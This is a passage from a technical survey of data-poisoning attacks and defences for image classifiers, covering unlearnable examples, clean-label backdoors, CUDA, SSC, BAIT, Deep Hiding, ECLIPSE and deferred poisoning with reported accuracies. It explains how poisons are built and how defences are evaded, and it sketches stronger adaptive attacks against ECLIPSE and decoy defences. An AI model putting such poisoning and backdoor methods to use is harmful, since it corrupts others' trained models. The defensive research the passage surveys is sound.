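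Zhu, Yu and Gao propose a defence that resembles VESPR but needs less computation. They train a network with one hidden layer on the poisoned pictures, using adversarial training, and compute the noise that most increases this small network's loss. They add that noise to the pictures once, then train a ResNet-18 on them with the strong random cropping and recolouring that contrastive learning uses. The small network is bad at recognising objects but learns the poison easily. It fits only 57.3% of clean training pictures but 99.8% of those with error-minimising noise, so noise that increases its loss should mostly disrupt the poison.

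On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, this brought accuracy to 88.0%, compared with 84.0% for adversarial training, and took less than a third of the time. Accuracy fell to 10.7%, barely above no defence, without the strong augmentation, and to 75.6% without the noise. Against the adversarial poison, the full defence reached 61.2%, while adversarial training reached 84.8%. The small network fits that poison almost as easily as the others, so it should find the shortcut there too. This suggests that disrupting an easy pattern isn't enough when the poison also contains features that belong to a class.

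### Weakening the object in clean-label backdoors

When an attacker puts a trigger on a picture of a ship and labels it "bird", the object contradicts the label, so the network can lower its loss on that picture only by using the trigger or memorising the picture. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of birds already labelled "bird". The network can predict the label from the bird itself, with little need for the trigger.

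*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes clean-label backdoor attacks as challenging and lists three ways to carry them out: designing a strong trigger, using feature collision, or suppressing the features that distinguish the class. Suppression is the reverse of main-feature enhancement, because the attacker makes those features less informative so that the model learns to rely on the trigger.

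The label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Madry, which appears as CL in the tests of AttentionMix, weakens the main features. Before adding the trigger, the attacker alters pictures of the target class, either with adversarial changes or with a generative model. A person can still recognise a bird in an altered picture, for example, but the bird is harder for a network to recognise, so the network relies on the trigger instead. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, this attack succeeded 89.5% of the time against an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy was still 94.4%.

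Attacks don't always need to weaken the object. SIG adds faint stripes and leaves the object otherwise unchanged, yet it succeeded 99.3% of the time in the same tests. It did much worse in the experiments on AttentionMix, so the result depends heavily on the settings. The attacks also use different triggers, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the label-consistent attack's success comes from the damaged objects. Running that attack with the same trigger on unaltered birds would measure this.

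The third assumption fails for pictures poisoned by the label-consistent attack, because the classifier can no longer readily use their main features. If adversarial changes have pushed a network's internal representation of a bird towards the ship class, a defence that amplified this representation would make the bird look even more like a ship to the network. Only a small part of the data is damaged, though, and the network still learns what birds look like from the clean pictures. If a defender could repair the altered birds, the trigger would become redundant again. That would be a natural use for main-feature enhancement. A fairly direct test would be to enhance only the altered pictures, leave the trigger unchanged, and measure how often the attack succeeds.

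*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) calls weakening the main features "clean feature suppression". It considers attackers who can reach only part of the training data. They use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to reduce the influence of the main features, and they also make the poisoned features more prominent. This again puts the third assumption at risk. The use of CLIP also weakens a remedy that seemed promising earlier, taking the main features from a network trained on other data. If the defender's trusted network represents objects much as CLIP does, the attacker may already have suppressed the features the defender would look for.

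An attacker can also exploit weak main features without changing any object, by choosing pictures in which those features are already weak. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that raise their success rate by poisoning "hard" pictures instead of random ones. A bird half hidden by leaves is presumably a good candidate, since a network has trouble linking the visible parts to the label and will readily learn a clear trigger. This selection breaks the third assumption. Enhancement might help if the bird is only dim, but no processing can strengthen a wing that the photograph doesn't show. The defender also can't treat weak features as a sign of tampering, because every real collection contains difficult pictures.

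### Blurring every object in a class

CUDA (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) weakens the object's features and adds the shortcut in one operation. It applies a different convolution filter to each class, replacing every pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours. This removes fine detail that the network would need to recognise the object.

A small example shows why the usual budget doesn't apply. Suppose a row of pixels crosses an edge where brightness rises from 40 to 200, and the filter gives each pixel half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The last dark pixel becomes 0.25 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = 80, and the first bright one becomes 160. Both change by 40 steps, five times the usual limit of 8. The filter changes nothing in a region of even brightness.

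The poison is thus largest along the outlines of objects, where many main features are. It also does not exist apart from the picture, so the noise-alone test cannot work on it. The brightness test of Zhu, Yu and Gao fails for a related reason. They add or subtract half of the full brightness range at every pixel, train a ResNet-18 on the result, and measure its accuracy on unshifted held-out pictures. The shift ruins much of what the network could learn from objects but leaves most additive noise readable. After a downward shift, a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 scored 49.1%, and one trained on error-minimising noise scored 97.9%. The network trained on CUDA scored only 13.6%, below the clean one, so the test would classify the poisoned set as clean.

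A linear model detected CUDA, fitting 97.9% of its pictures compared with 46.5% of clean ones. It's somewhat surprising that such a simple model can recognise a blur. Filters with different weights may also change the overall brightness or contrast of a class, which would be an easier cue than the blur and might explain why a brightness shift disrupts CUDA. Rescaling the pictures in every class to the same brightness and contrast and refitting the linear model would test this.

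Two of the four assumptions fail against CUDA. Some main features don't survive the blur, and the poison lies within those that do. If the defender increases the contrast by doubling every difference in brightness, the edge in the example becomes twice as strong, and so does the change that the filter made to it.

Sharpening has a similar weakness. Applying one filter after another is equivalent to applying a single combined filter, so if the defender sharpens every picture the same way, each class still has its own combined filter. The birds may look crisper, but their filter still differs from the ships' filter, and the network can use that difference. To restore the objects properly, the defender would have to estimate and undo each class's filter separately, and even then could not recover detail that a filter had removed completely.

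Varying the treatment from picture to picture attacks the shortcut more directly. If the defender blurs each picture by a different random amount, the pictures in a class no longer share one blur, so the blur becomes a less reliable guide to the label. *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (AAAI 2025) proposes such a defence. A detector based on edge pixels first identifies pictures with convolutional poison. The defence then breaks up the pattern that a class's pictures share by multiplying each picture by a random matrix, using bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels.

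This makes the poison less reliable without making the objects any clearer, so it is closer to removal than to main-feature enhancement. The network also learns from pictures that are distorted twice but must then classify sharp ones. VESPR has the same mismatch between training and use, and it recovered only part of the accuracy lost to CUDA. Some of the remaining loss is probably due to detail that the blur destroyed, which a stronger learner or a weaker shortcut cannot restore.

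## Attacks that build the poison from meaningful image features

CUDA distorts features that the object already has. An attacker can also add real features of the wrong class, such as faint traces of a cat in a photograph labelled "dog". A defence that strengthens every feature that helps distinguish the classes may then strengthen the poison too.

### Adversarial examples under their original labels

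Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) introduced the attack that the VESPR tests call the adversarial poison in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean pictures, then changed each picture by up to 8/255 to maximise this network's loss, and kept the original labels. In another version, they chose one wrong class for each true class and pushed all pictures of the true class towards the wrong one, so that all dog pictures, for example, moved towards "cat".

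A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures reached 6.3% test accuracy. Error-minimising noise did less damage, and random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.5%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the lower result suggests that the network had learned something that pointed to the wrong classes. Fowl and colleagues think that the network learns to connect the cat features in the altered dog pictures with the label "dog", and then labels ordinary cats as dogs.

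To test this, they gave each altered picture the label that the first network now assigned to it, so a dog pushed towards "cat" was labelled "cat". A network trained on the relabelled pictures reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for clean data. The added features must therefore be useful for recognising ordinary cats. The result probably wasn't just due to the new labels passing on the first network's knowledge, because when Fowl and colleagues trained on photographs of house numbers labelled by that network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was not comparable. The poisoned network also confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked, which fits the explanation that it had learned the added features.

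On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the version with chosen targets cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, while the version without them cut it to 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that without chosen targets, the attack moves most pictures towards a few classes, so the added features predict the label poorly and make a weaker poison.

Adversarial training brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 83.0%. A change of 8/255 is enough to add the cat features, so a change of similar size can cancel them, but it can't easily remove the dog's shape. Enhancement can therefore work against a poison built from meaningful features if it favours features that are hard to remove with small changes.

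### Two real features that disagree

Extending the two-feature example shows what happens when enhancement cannot make this distinction. The main feature again averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other. The second feature is now real but weak, averaging +1 and −1 in ordinary pictures. The attacker reverses and exaggerates these averages to −8 and +8 in the training set. All noise has a standard deviation of 1.

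The best linear rule for the training set gives the features weights of 2 and −8. In an ordinary picture from the positive class, they contribute 4 and −8 on average, so their sum averages −4, with a standard deviation of about 8.25. The rule's accuracy is 31.4%, compared with 68.6% when the planted feature is equally strong but meaningless.

| Features whose noise the defender halves in training and test pictures | Test accuracy |
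|---|---|
| Neither | 31.4% |
| Main feature only | 81.4% |
| Both | 16.6% |

Enhancing both features roughly halves the accuracy, because the reversed feature was already the more reliable of the two in the training set and gains more weight.

### Poison made from robust features

When a picture of a dog is poisoned with traces of a cat, adversarial training separates the two because small changes overturn the cat features more easily than the dog features. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) tried to remove this difference in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*. They made the noise with a network that had been adversarially trained. Noise that fools such a network should contain robust features of the wrong class, which survive small changes.

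The poison could change each image by up to 32/255, four times the usual budget, and was tested on networks trained against changes of 8/255. Noise from an ordinary network had almost no effect on robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly after someone has altered them to fool it. Noise from an adversarially trained network cut robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

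The attack worked when every picture in a class moved towards the same wrong class. It failed when the target class was random, or when it was the class to which the network gave the highest or lowest probability for each picture.

The finished attack, ADVIN, alternates between moving the pictures towards their target classes and adversarially training the source network to assign the moved pictures to those classes. It stops when the network assigns 99% of them to their targets, usually within one epoch.

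Under adversarial training, ADVIN reduced ordinary test accuracy from 85.1% to 56.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.5% to 46.7% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.7% to 0.6%. The poison also worked on networks trained without adversarial training, which reached only 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The large budget probably explains part of this, since Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that a large enough pattern can survive adversarial training whether or not it is a meaningful image feature. However, the noise from the ordinary network had little effect with the same budget, so the kind of feature matters too.

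A defender can respond by training against larger changes. At 16/255, accuracy was 67.4% with poisoned CIFAR-10 and 67.9% with clean data, both far below the 85.1% from clean data at 8/255. Having some clean pictures helps more. With 80% of the pictures poisoned, adversarial training reached 80.6%, compared with 74.0% when it used only the clean 20%. The poisoned pictures improved the network, presumably because the clean ones showed it which features belonged to which label.

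The approach looks much weaker at the usual budget of 8/255. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Meng, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar attack, entangled features, at that budget. It lowered accuracy under adversarial training from 84.2% to 75.9%, and ordinary training still reached 91.5%. In the same tests, the one-pixel shortcut lowered accuracy under adversarial training to 9.4%. A poison without meaningful features can therefore survive adversarial training if it changes one pixel by much more than the defence allows for.

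### Why pretrained layers weaken earlier poisons

A defender can also bring in main features from other data. Many developers take a network already trained on a large image collection (pretraining) and continue training it on their own pictures (fine-tuning). They can update all the parameters or freeze some layers.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier poisons on networks trained this way. ResNet-18 has four groups of layers, with group 1 closest to the pixels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

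| Training pictures | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, groups 3 and 4 frozen | Pretrained, groups 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.4% | 93.4% | 90.5% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.5% | 43.2% | 64.9% |
| NTGA | 11.8% | 14.6% | 67.1% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.3% | 24.8% | 45.8% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.9% | 12.4% | 79.3% |

Freezing the early layers helped against all four poisons but lowered performance on clean data by about three points. Freezing the late layers helped much less. The difference was clearest with autoregressive noise, which ruined a network whose early layers could still be trained but did fairly little harm to one whose early layers were frozen.

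Freezing the pretrained layers isn't always necessary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 61.8% with error-minimising noise, 74.5% with the robust version of that noise and 84.1% with clean pictures. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. The 84.1% is well below the 95% that a ResNet-18 can reach when trained from scratch, so the fine-tuning may have left the pretrained features largely intact. Longer training or larger steps might give the poison more influence.

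Wang, Ni and colleagues explain the effect by describing the early layers as a semantic filter, which passes on the content of natural pictures and suppresses the noise. To measure this, they compared the features Φ of a clean picture x with those of the same picture after adding the noise δ:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖.

This ratio grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch but stayed low in networks with frozen, pretrained early layers. The paper attributes the difference to the pretrained layers' weaker response to rapid, high-frequency changes in brightness. Natural pictures consist mostly of gradual changes, while the noise has relatively more of its energy in rapid ones.

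A simpler explanation is that frozen layers can't adapt to amplify the noise, whatever features they contain. To study the features' role, Wang, Ni and colleagues attached small classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, so those layers had to learn features that separate the classes. With early layers pretrained on CIFAR-100 and then frozen, this raised accuracy under error-minimising noise from 57.7% to 72.0%. The layers were frozen in both cases, so what they had learned made a difference. Freezing early layers with random weights would show how much freezing alone contributes.

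These results are good evidence for the idea behind main-feature enhancement. The added classifiers strengthen the main features before the network trains on any poison, and the network then learns more from the poisoned pictures.

### Noise that passes the early layers

An attacker who knows which pretrained network the defender will use can optimise the noise against it. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that this worked well when the defender started from the same pretrained weights, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the weights were different.

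Their own attack, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), aims to pass the early layers of any pretrained network. It uses a surrogate, which stands in for the defender's network, and a frozen reference network that supplies natural early features. For each batch, the attacker does the following:

1. Save the surrogate's parameters.
2. Train the surrogate for a few steps on the poisoned pictures, with a penalty if its early features differ from those of the reference network.
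3. Adjust the noise to lower the surrogate's classification loss, and keep it within 8/255.
4. Restore the saved parameters.

The penalty is

‖Gram(g(x + δ)) − Gram(g_ref(x))‖²,

where g and g_ref are the early layers of the surrogate and the reference network. Each channel in these layers responds to one kind of pattern. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds together, added up over all positions, so it describes the textures in a picture without saying where they are.

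Only the classification loss updates the noise, so the penalty makes the noise "semantic" indirectly, by changing the surrogate. The noise is optimised to fool a network whose early layers respond much like those of a pretrained network.

The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The early layers are frozen in every row except the first. The last row uses the added classifiers during pretraining.

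| Training of the defender's network | Error-minimising | NTGA | Robust error-minimising | Autoregressive | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 18.5% | 11.8% | 17.3% | 13.9% | 12.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 65.2% | 66.8% | 50.4% | 64.1% | 33.0% |
| Pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet | 53.6% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 62.4% | 22.7% |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 52.5% | 53.7% | 38.3% |
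| CIFAR-100, added classifiers | 72.0% | 69.7% | 56.2% | 66.9% | 47.2% |

SSC also did more damage than the seven other attacks tested when the defender used a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 or a VGG-11, though VGG-11 still reached 42.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet pretraining and a ResNet-18, accuracy under SSC was 24.4% on CIFAR-100 and 31.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper gives no clean accuracy for those two datasets, so it is hard to judge how much the poison lowered accuracy.

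SSC makes the filter less effective, but better early features still improve accuracy. Pretraining raised accuracy under SSC from 12.3% to between 22.7% and 38.3%, and the added classifiers raised it to 47.2%. Accuracy reached 55.3% when Wang, Ni and colleagues gave those classifiers their greatest weight. If stronger early features mainly amplified the poison, accuracy would have fallen.

It is also unclear whether SSC's noise carries information about a class. Matching the textures of natural pictures could help the noise pass the early layers even if it looks nothing like a bird. To test this, researchers could add the noise made for birds to pictures of ships and run them through a network trained only on clean data. If the network often classified the ships as birds, the noise would contain real features of birds. Wang, Ni and colleagues report no such test, nor any results for adversarial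 training or compression.

### A pattern that overrides pretrained features

BAIT, the attack by Li and colleagues, makes one pattern for each class, and the patterns are not designed to look natural. It trains a pretrained surrogate on, say, bird pictures with the bird pattern and the label "bird". It then adjusts the bird pattern until the surrogate also gives the label "bird" to pictures of other objects with that pattern added. Zhu, Yu and Gao swapped patterns between classes in this way to measure how far noise overrides the object, whereas BAIT makes overriding the object the goal of the attack. The swaps begin with classes that the surrogate easily confuses and end with the least similar ones, so the pattern has to overcome increasingly clear evidence from the object.

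On CIFAR-10, BAIT reduced the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 to 14.4%, while six earlier attacks left it between 23.2% and 82.7%. Li and colleagues also remade three of the earlier attacks with pretrained surrogates, and the most effective of these still left accuracy at 56.1%. BAIT probably succeeds because it trains the pattern to override the object, since access to pretrained features does not explain the result.

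JPEG compression at quality 50 barely helped, with 17.1% accuracy. At quality 10, which visibly damages the pictures, accuracy reached 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for clean pictures compressed the same way. The stronger compression therefore weakened the pattern but left enough of the objects for the network to learn from.

BAIT shows that a network can start training with good main features and still stop relying on them. However, Li and colleagues trained every layer and did not test freezing the early ones, which helped against the other poisons. They also report no results for adversarial training.

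### Hiding one picture inside another

Meng and colleagues use a poison with an obvious meaning. Their method, Deep Hiding, conceals a picture of an unrelated object in every picture in a class. In one of their examples, pictures of snakes contain a faint desk, and an attention map of the trained network highlights the desk.

They make the hidden pictures with an image generator, using descriptions that differ as much as possible between classes. All the hidden objects within a class have the same outline. A second network blends each hidden picture into a training picture, mainly in its fine detail, and changes each pixel by at most 8/255. In the version shown below, every training picture in a class contains the same hidden picture.

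Meng and colleagues argue that shapes should survive treatments that destroy simple noise. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Treatment of the training data | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Deep Hiding | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, Deep Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.6% | 10.1% | 63.9% | 2.4% |
| Greyscale | 92.8% | 10.3% | 68.4% | 1.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 90.9% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 10.2% |
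| JPEG, quality 10 | 85.2% | 84.0% | 56.8% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 84.2% | 82.2% | 48.2% | 42.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the claim holds for greyscale but fails for compression and adversarial training. AVATAR, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, recovered 87.4% accuracy. Self-supervised learning with SimCLR reached 71.3%, close to its 74.0% on clean data. The hidden shapes survive compression much better in the larger ImageNet pictures, which have more room for them. Adversarial training still recovered most of its clean-data accuracy, though that was only 48.2%.

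A defender needs only one treatment that works, so the highest accuracy across treatments is more informative than the average, which Meng and colleagues emphasise. The average accuracy was 33.0% on CIFAR-10, lower than for any other attack they tested.

Deep Hiding would be a difficult test for defences that strengthen contours or regions of high attention. RIFENet's structure module has no basis for treating the snake's outline as relevant and the desk's as irrelevant, and an attention map would highlight the desk. However, no experiment has yet shown that the meaning of the hidden object matters. The same faint desk appears in every snake picture, so it may work only because it is a fixed pattern. Scrambling the hidden pictures while keeping their strength and range of detail would help to show whether the object's meaning or the fixed pattern is responsible.

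### Type I poisoning

The attacks described so far change what a network detects while a person sees almost no difference. In *Type I poisoning attack and its feature analysis*, Wang, Chen and Huang (2025) instead change a picture so much that a person sees another class, while the network still represents it as the original one.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a particular handwritten 3 as an 8. In type I poisoning, the attacker starts with a 3 and reshapes it until people see an 8, but keeps the network's output close to its output for a 3. The picture gets the label "8", which looks correct. After training on such pictures, the network associates features of a 3 with the label "8" and misclassifies the chosen digit.

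Wang, Chen and Huang contrast type I poisoning with clean-label perturbation, which makes small changes that affect the network but that people ignore. In their account, clean-label perturbation exploits features that the network shouldn't use, while type I poisoning exploits features that it has failed to learn. The resulting pictures are more alike than this suggests, since feature collision can also produce a picture that looks like an 8, has the label "8" and resembles a 3 to the network. The clearest difference is that type I poisoning isn't limited to small perturbations. The change would be obvious to an inspector who compared the picture with its original, though one who saw only the finished picture might find nothing wrong.

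The attack makes the pictures with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The attack adjusts the code until a second classifier, which stands in for a person, assigns the picture to the new class and the attacked network does not.

The experiments tested five networks on CIFAR-10, with 0.1% of the training pictures poisoned and 577 attacks on each network. An attack succeeded if the network gave the chosen picture the intended wrong label.

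| Network | Accuracy without poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.3% | 75.2% |
| VGG-16 | 94.9% | 71.6% |
| ConvNet | 93.7% | 79.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.6% | 77.5% |

Wang, Chen and Huang then tried four defences on ResNet-50 and report defence success rates of 17.9% for Gaussian smoothing, 19.5% for CutMix, 22.9% for Mixup and 24.2% for Cutout. They do not define this rate. If it is the share of attacks that failed, the defences had almost no effect, because 23.4% of attacks on ResNet-50 failed without any defence. They conclude that type I poisoning needs different defences from earlier attacks, but they did not test the same four defences against feature collision for comparison. They also did not test adversarial training or any method that strengthens features.

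The paper's own explanation of the attack implies that some forms of enhancement should help, but amplifying the features that the network already uses would make the reshaped 8 look even more like a 3. If the network instead learned the features that people use to recognise an 8, it would represent the poisoned picture as an 8 and would no longer learn anything false from the label. Pretraining on other data might supply those features, and repeating the attack on a pretrained network with frozen early layers would test this directly.

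## How defences are tested against attackers who adapt

The SSC and BAIT attacks target defenders who rely on pretrained features, and anyone who publishes a defence can expect attacks designed against it. Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it. But the people who build the adaptive attack have usually built the defence too, so they have little reason to make the attack strong.

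### ECLIPSE: burying the poison in noise

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, take the rival approach to enhancement and try to remove the poison from each picture before training. They assume that the defender also has a few clean images of the same kind, 2,000 for CIFAR-10. On copies of these they train a diffusion model, a network that learns to take random noise out of a picture in many small steps. Each poisoned picture then goes through three stages:

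1. The defender adds random noise to the picture x, which gives √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. Here ε is Gaussian noise, and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in 100 steps, ideally taking the poison with it.
3. The defender turns the picture grey with a probability of 40% and adds a little fresh noise.

The last stage deals with poisons that survive the first two, such as smooth patterns of colour. Without it, accuracy averaged 60.2% over eight poisons, compared with 83.8% for the full method.

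Wang and colleagues prove that adding noise never moves the poisoned pictures further from the clean ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The proof doesn't depend on the limit on the size of the poison, so it also covers CUDA's blur, yet the same researchers concede that ECLIPSE is not very effective against blurs. The proof applies equally to pictures of birds and pictures of ships, which noise also makes more alike, so it doesn't show that the poison disappears before the object does, as the defence requires.

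Wang and colleagues ran broader experiments than most, comparing ECLIPSE with ten other defences against eight published poisons and one adaptive attack. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SEP builds its noise from several saved copies of a network, and EFP was an attempt to defeat adversarial training.

| Defence | No poison | Error-minimising | SEP | EFP | Adaptive attack | Average of nine attacks |
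|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 17.6% | 9.0% | 86.6% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| Greyscale | – | 88.4% | 7.6% | 86.5% | 34.4% | 52.1% |
| JPEG compression | 85.2% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 70.5% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 68.3% | 63.2% | 71.5% | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| ECLIPSE | 90.4% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 77.2% | 82.6% | 83.7% |

ECLIPSE has the best average and lowers accuracy on clean data by 4.5 points, about half as much as JPEG compression does. However, a defender with 2,000 clean images could more simply train four networks, one with no defence and one each with greyscale, JPEG compression and adversarial training, and keep whichever classifies those images best. Based on the figures in *ECLIPSE*, the best of the four for each attack averages 83.8% across the nine attacks, slightly more than ECLIPSE itself. On unpoisoned data, she would choose the undefended network and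 keep the full 95.0%. This calculation slightly overstates the result because it selects networks by their test accuracy, and an attacker could make the choice harder by mixing several poisons in one dataset. Still, this method is a demanding baseline, and it needs no diffusion model.

JPEG compression does even better on larger images. Wang and colleagues report an average of 62.1% for ECLIPSE and 61.9% for JPEG with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but these figures include clean data. On the three poisons alone, JPEG averages 60.5% and ECLIPSE 60.4%. JPEG is also slightly ahead on the poisons with a DenseNet-121. All three poisons have fine-grained patterns, which compression handles well, so the comparison leaves out smoother poisons that might have favoured ECLIPSE.

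The comparison may also understate how well AVATAR, one of the ten rival defences, can work. AVATAR uses diffusion and worked well against Deep Hiding on CIFAR-10, but it averages only 61.1% here. For all eight published poisons, its scores match those of ECLIPSE's diffusion step alone to the second decimal place, so Wang and colleagues probably ran AVATAR with the diffusion model they had trained on 2,000 images. That is a fair test for a defender who has no more images than that, but it doesn't measure AVATAR's performance with the large clean set it was designed to use.

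### An adaptive attack that misses the defence

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the structure of the diffusion model and the details of the defence's last stage. She takes the network inside the diffusion model, replaces its final layer so that it classifies pictures, and computes error-minimising noise against it, including the greying and extra noise in the computation. ECLIPSE kept 82.6% accuracy against this attack.

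Adversarial training kept 82.8% against the same attack, though the attack wasn't designed to defeat it. EFP reduced ECLIPSE to 77.2% without having been designed for ECLIPSE. An adaptive attack that does less damage than an existing one has probably missed the defence's weak point.

The likely reason is that the noise was never put through the purification. The attacker trained a model with the purifier's architecture to do a different job, then fooled that model. A stronger attacker would train her own diffusion model on clean pictures, put each poisoned picture through the purifier's noising and 100 steps, and adjust the poison until it misled a classifier trained on the output. Backpropagating through 100 steps takes a lot of memory, but a few larger steps might approximate them well enough.

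After the diffusion step alone, accuracy against SEP was only 45.0%, and Wang and colleagues found that the leftover poison looked very much like the features of the clean pictures. A purifier trained to produce natural pictures may keep whatever resembles one, so an attacker who adapts might choose semantic poisons. The resemblance is limited evidence for this, because Wang and colleagues obtained the leftover by subtracting the clean original from the purified picture. It therefore also contains the diffusion model's own mistakes, which would follow the outlines of the object even without poison. Purifying clean pictures and subtracting the originals in the same way would separate these mistakes from the poison.

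### Decoy shortcuts

Zhu and colleagues ran three adaptive tests on their decoy defence, the short branch that learns the backdoor beside the main network and that the defender deletes after training. The details of the design matter here. For each picture, the combined prediction is

P = w_main · P_main + w_decoy · P_decoy,

where each weight is that branch's share of the total entropy. The less certain branch therefore counts for more. If the entropy is 0.1 for the decoy and 0.9 for the main network, the main network gets 90% of the weight. This lets it learn ordinary pictures that the decoy happened to pick up first, but it would also push the main network to learn the trigger. Additional terms in the loss counteract this. They push apart the two branches' features and predictions for the same picture, hold the decoy close to what it learned in the previous epoch, and keep the main network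 away from that.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker uses her own network to optimise a faint trigger for each poisoned picture. One version makes the poisoned pictures slow to learn, and another stops the decoy from learning them. The defence kept attack success at or below 0.01% against both. In the third and hardest test, the attacker makes the features of a poisoned picture resemble those of the same picture without the trigger, so that the two branches have less to separate. The defence reduced attack success from 80.84% to 1.90% and raised test accuracy from 75.58% to 90.03%.

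The rise in accuracy raises a question about the comparison. The same kind of network reaches 91.2% on clean CIFAR-10 without a defence, and the ten ordinary attacks lower that by only a point or two on average. A network at 75.58% is therefore unusual, and is probably the attacker's own, trained together with the triggers under a constraint that no ordinary developer would impose. Zhu and colleagues explain the result by saying that the disguise doesn't carry over to a network trained without the attacker's objective. If so, the attack might fail against a freshly trained network with no defence. They don't report that control, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 1.90% the decoy caused.

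The attack is also hard to interpret because its description omits what keeps a trigger in the picture. The similarity objective can't do this, since it is highest when the attacker leaves the picture unchanged. The attacker takes only three optimisation steps at a time over ten epochs, and the test uses one dataset and one network.

Zhu and colleagues' other experiments suggest a more promising line of attack. Their decoy for this network has two blocks of layers. Using one or three blocks instead raised WaNet's attack success from 1.3% to above 80%, as did removing the attention module. The decoy has to be simple enough to learn the trigger over other features but capable enough to retain it. An adaptive attacker could make increasingly complex triggers until one falls outside that range. The defender could not tune the decoy in response, because she can't measure attack success without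 knowing the trigger. Zhu and colleagues leave attacks with more complex meaning to future work.

### Poison that waits until deployment

A defender who chooses a treatment by its accuracy on clean images assumes that damage from poisoning lowers that accuracy. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to break this assumption. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures more or less normally but becomes fragile, so small changes to a picture change how it is classified.

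Suppose somebody changes the pixels of a picture by h. The network's loss changes by approximately

g · h + ½ hᵀHh,

where g is the slope of the loss at that picture and H, the Hessian, records how the slope itself changes in every direction. A well-trained network has a low loss and a small slope at its training pictures, so the curvature in H largely determines how fast the loss climbs nearby. The attacker alternates between training a network on clean and poisoned copies of the pictures and adjusting the poison to keep the loss low while making H as large as possible. Computing H in full takes about 8 seconds, but multiplying it by a single vector takes 0.008 seconds and works nearly as well.

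The next table compares networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data poisoned with a budget of only 3/255. "Smallest change" is the size of the smallest alteration that flips the network's answer, as a percentage of the picture's size. DeepFool, a standard search method, estimates this value.

| Dataset and network | Training data | Test accuracy | Smallest change | Accuracy under random noise |
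|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Clean | 72% | 0.28% | – |
| | Poisoned | 72% | 0.09% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | 81% | 1.24% | 60% |
| | Poisoned | 76% | 0.39% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Clean | 89% | 1.19% | 80% |
| | Poisoned | 75% | 0.32% | 45% |

If curvature alone determined the smallest change, that change would be inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. The fall from 1.24% to 0.39% would then mean the curvature had increased roughly tenfold, and an ordinary accuracy test does not measure curvature.

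The AAAI 2026 version of *Deferred Poisoning*, by He, Tian and colleagues, describes the accuracies as almost the same. That is true on Tiny-ImageNet, but elsewhere accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, which would alarm most developers who knew what to expect. The attack is harder to notice when the attacker poisons less of the training data. With 60% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, VGG-16 kept 86% accuracy, but the smallest change to a picture that would fool it still fell from 1.19% to 0.65%. In availability poisoning, by contrast, clean pictures in the training data restore the network's accuracy.

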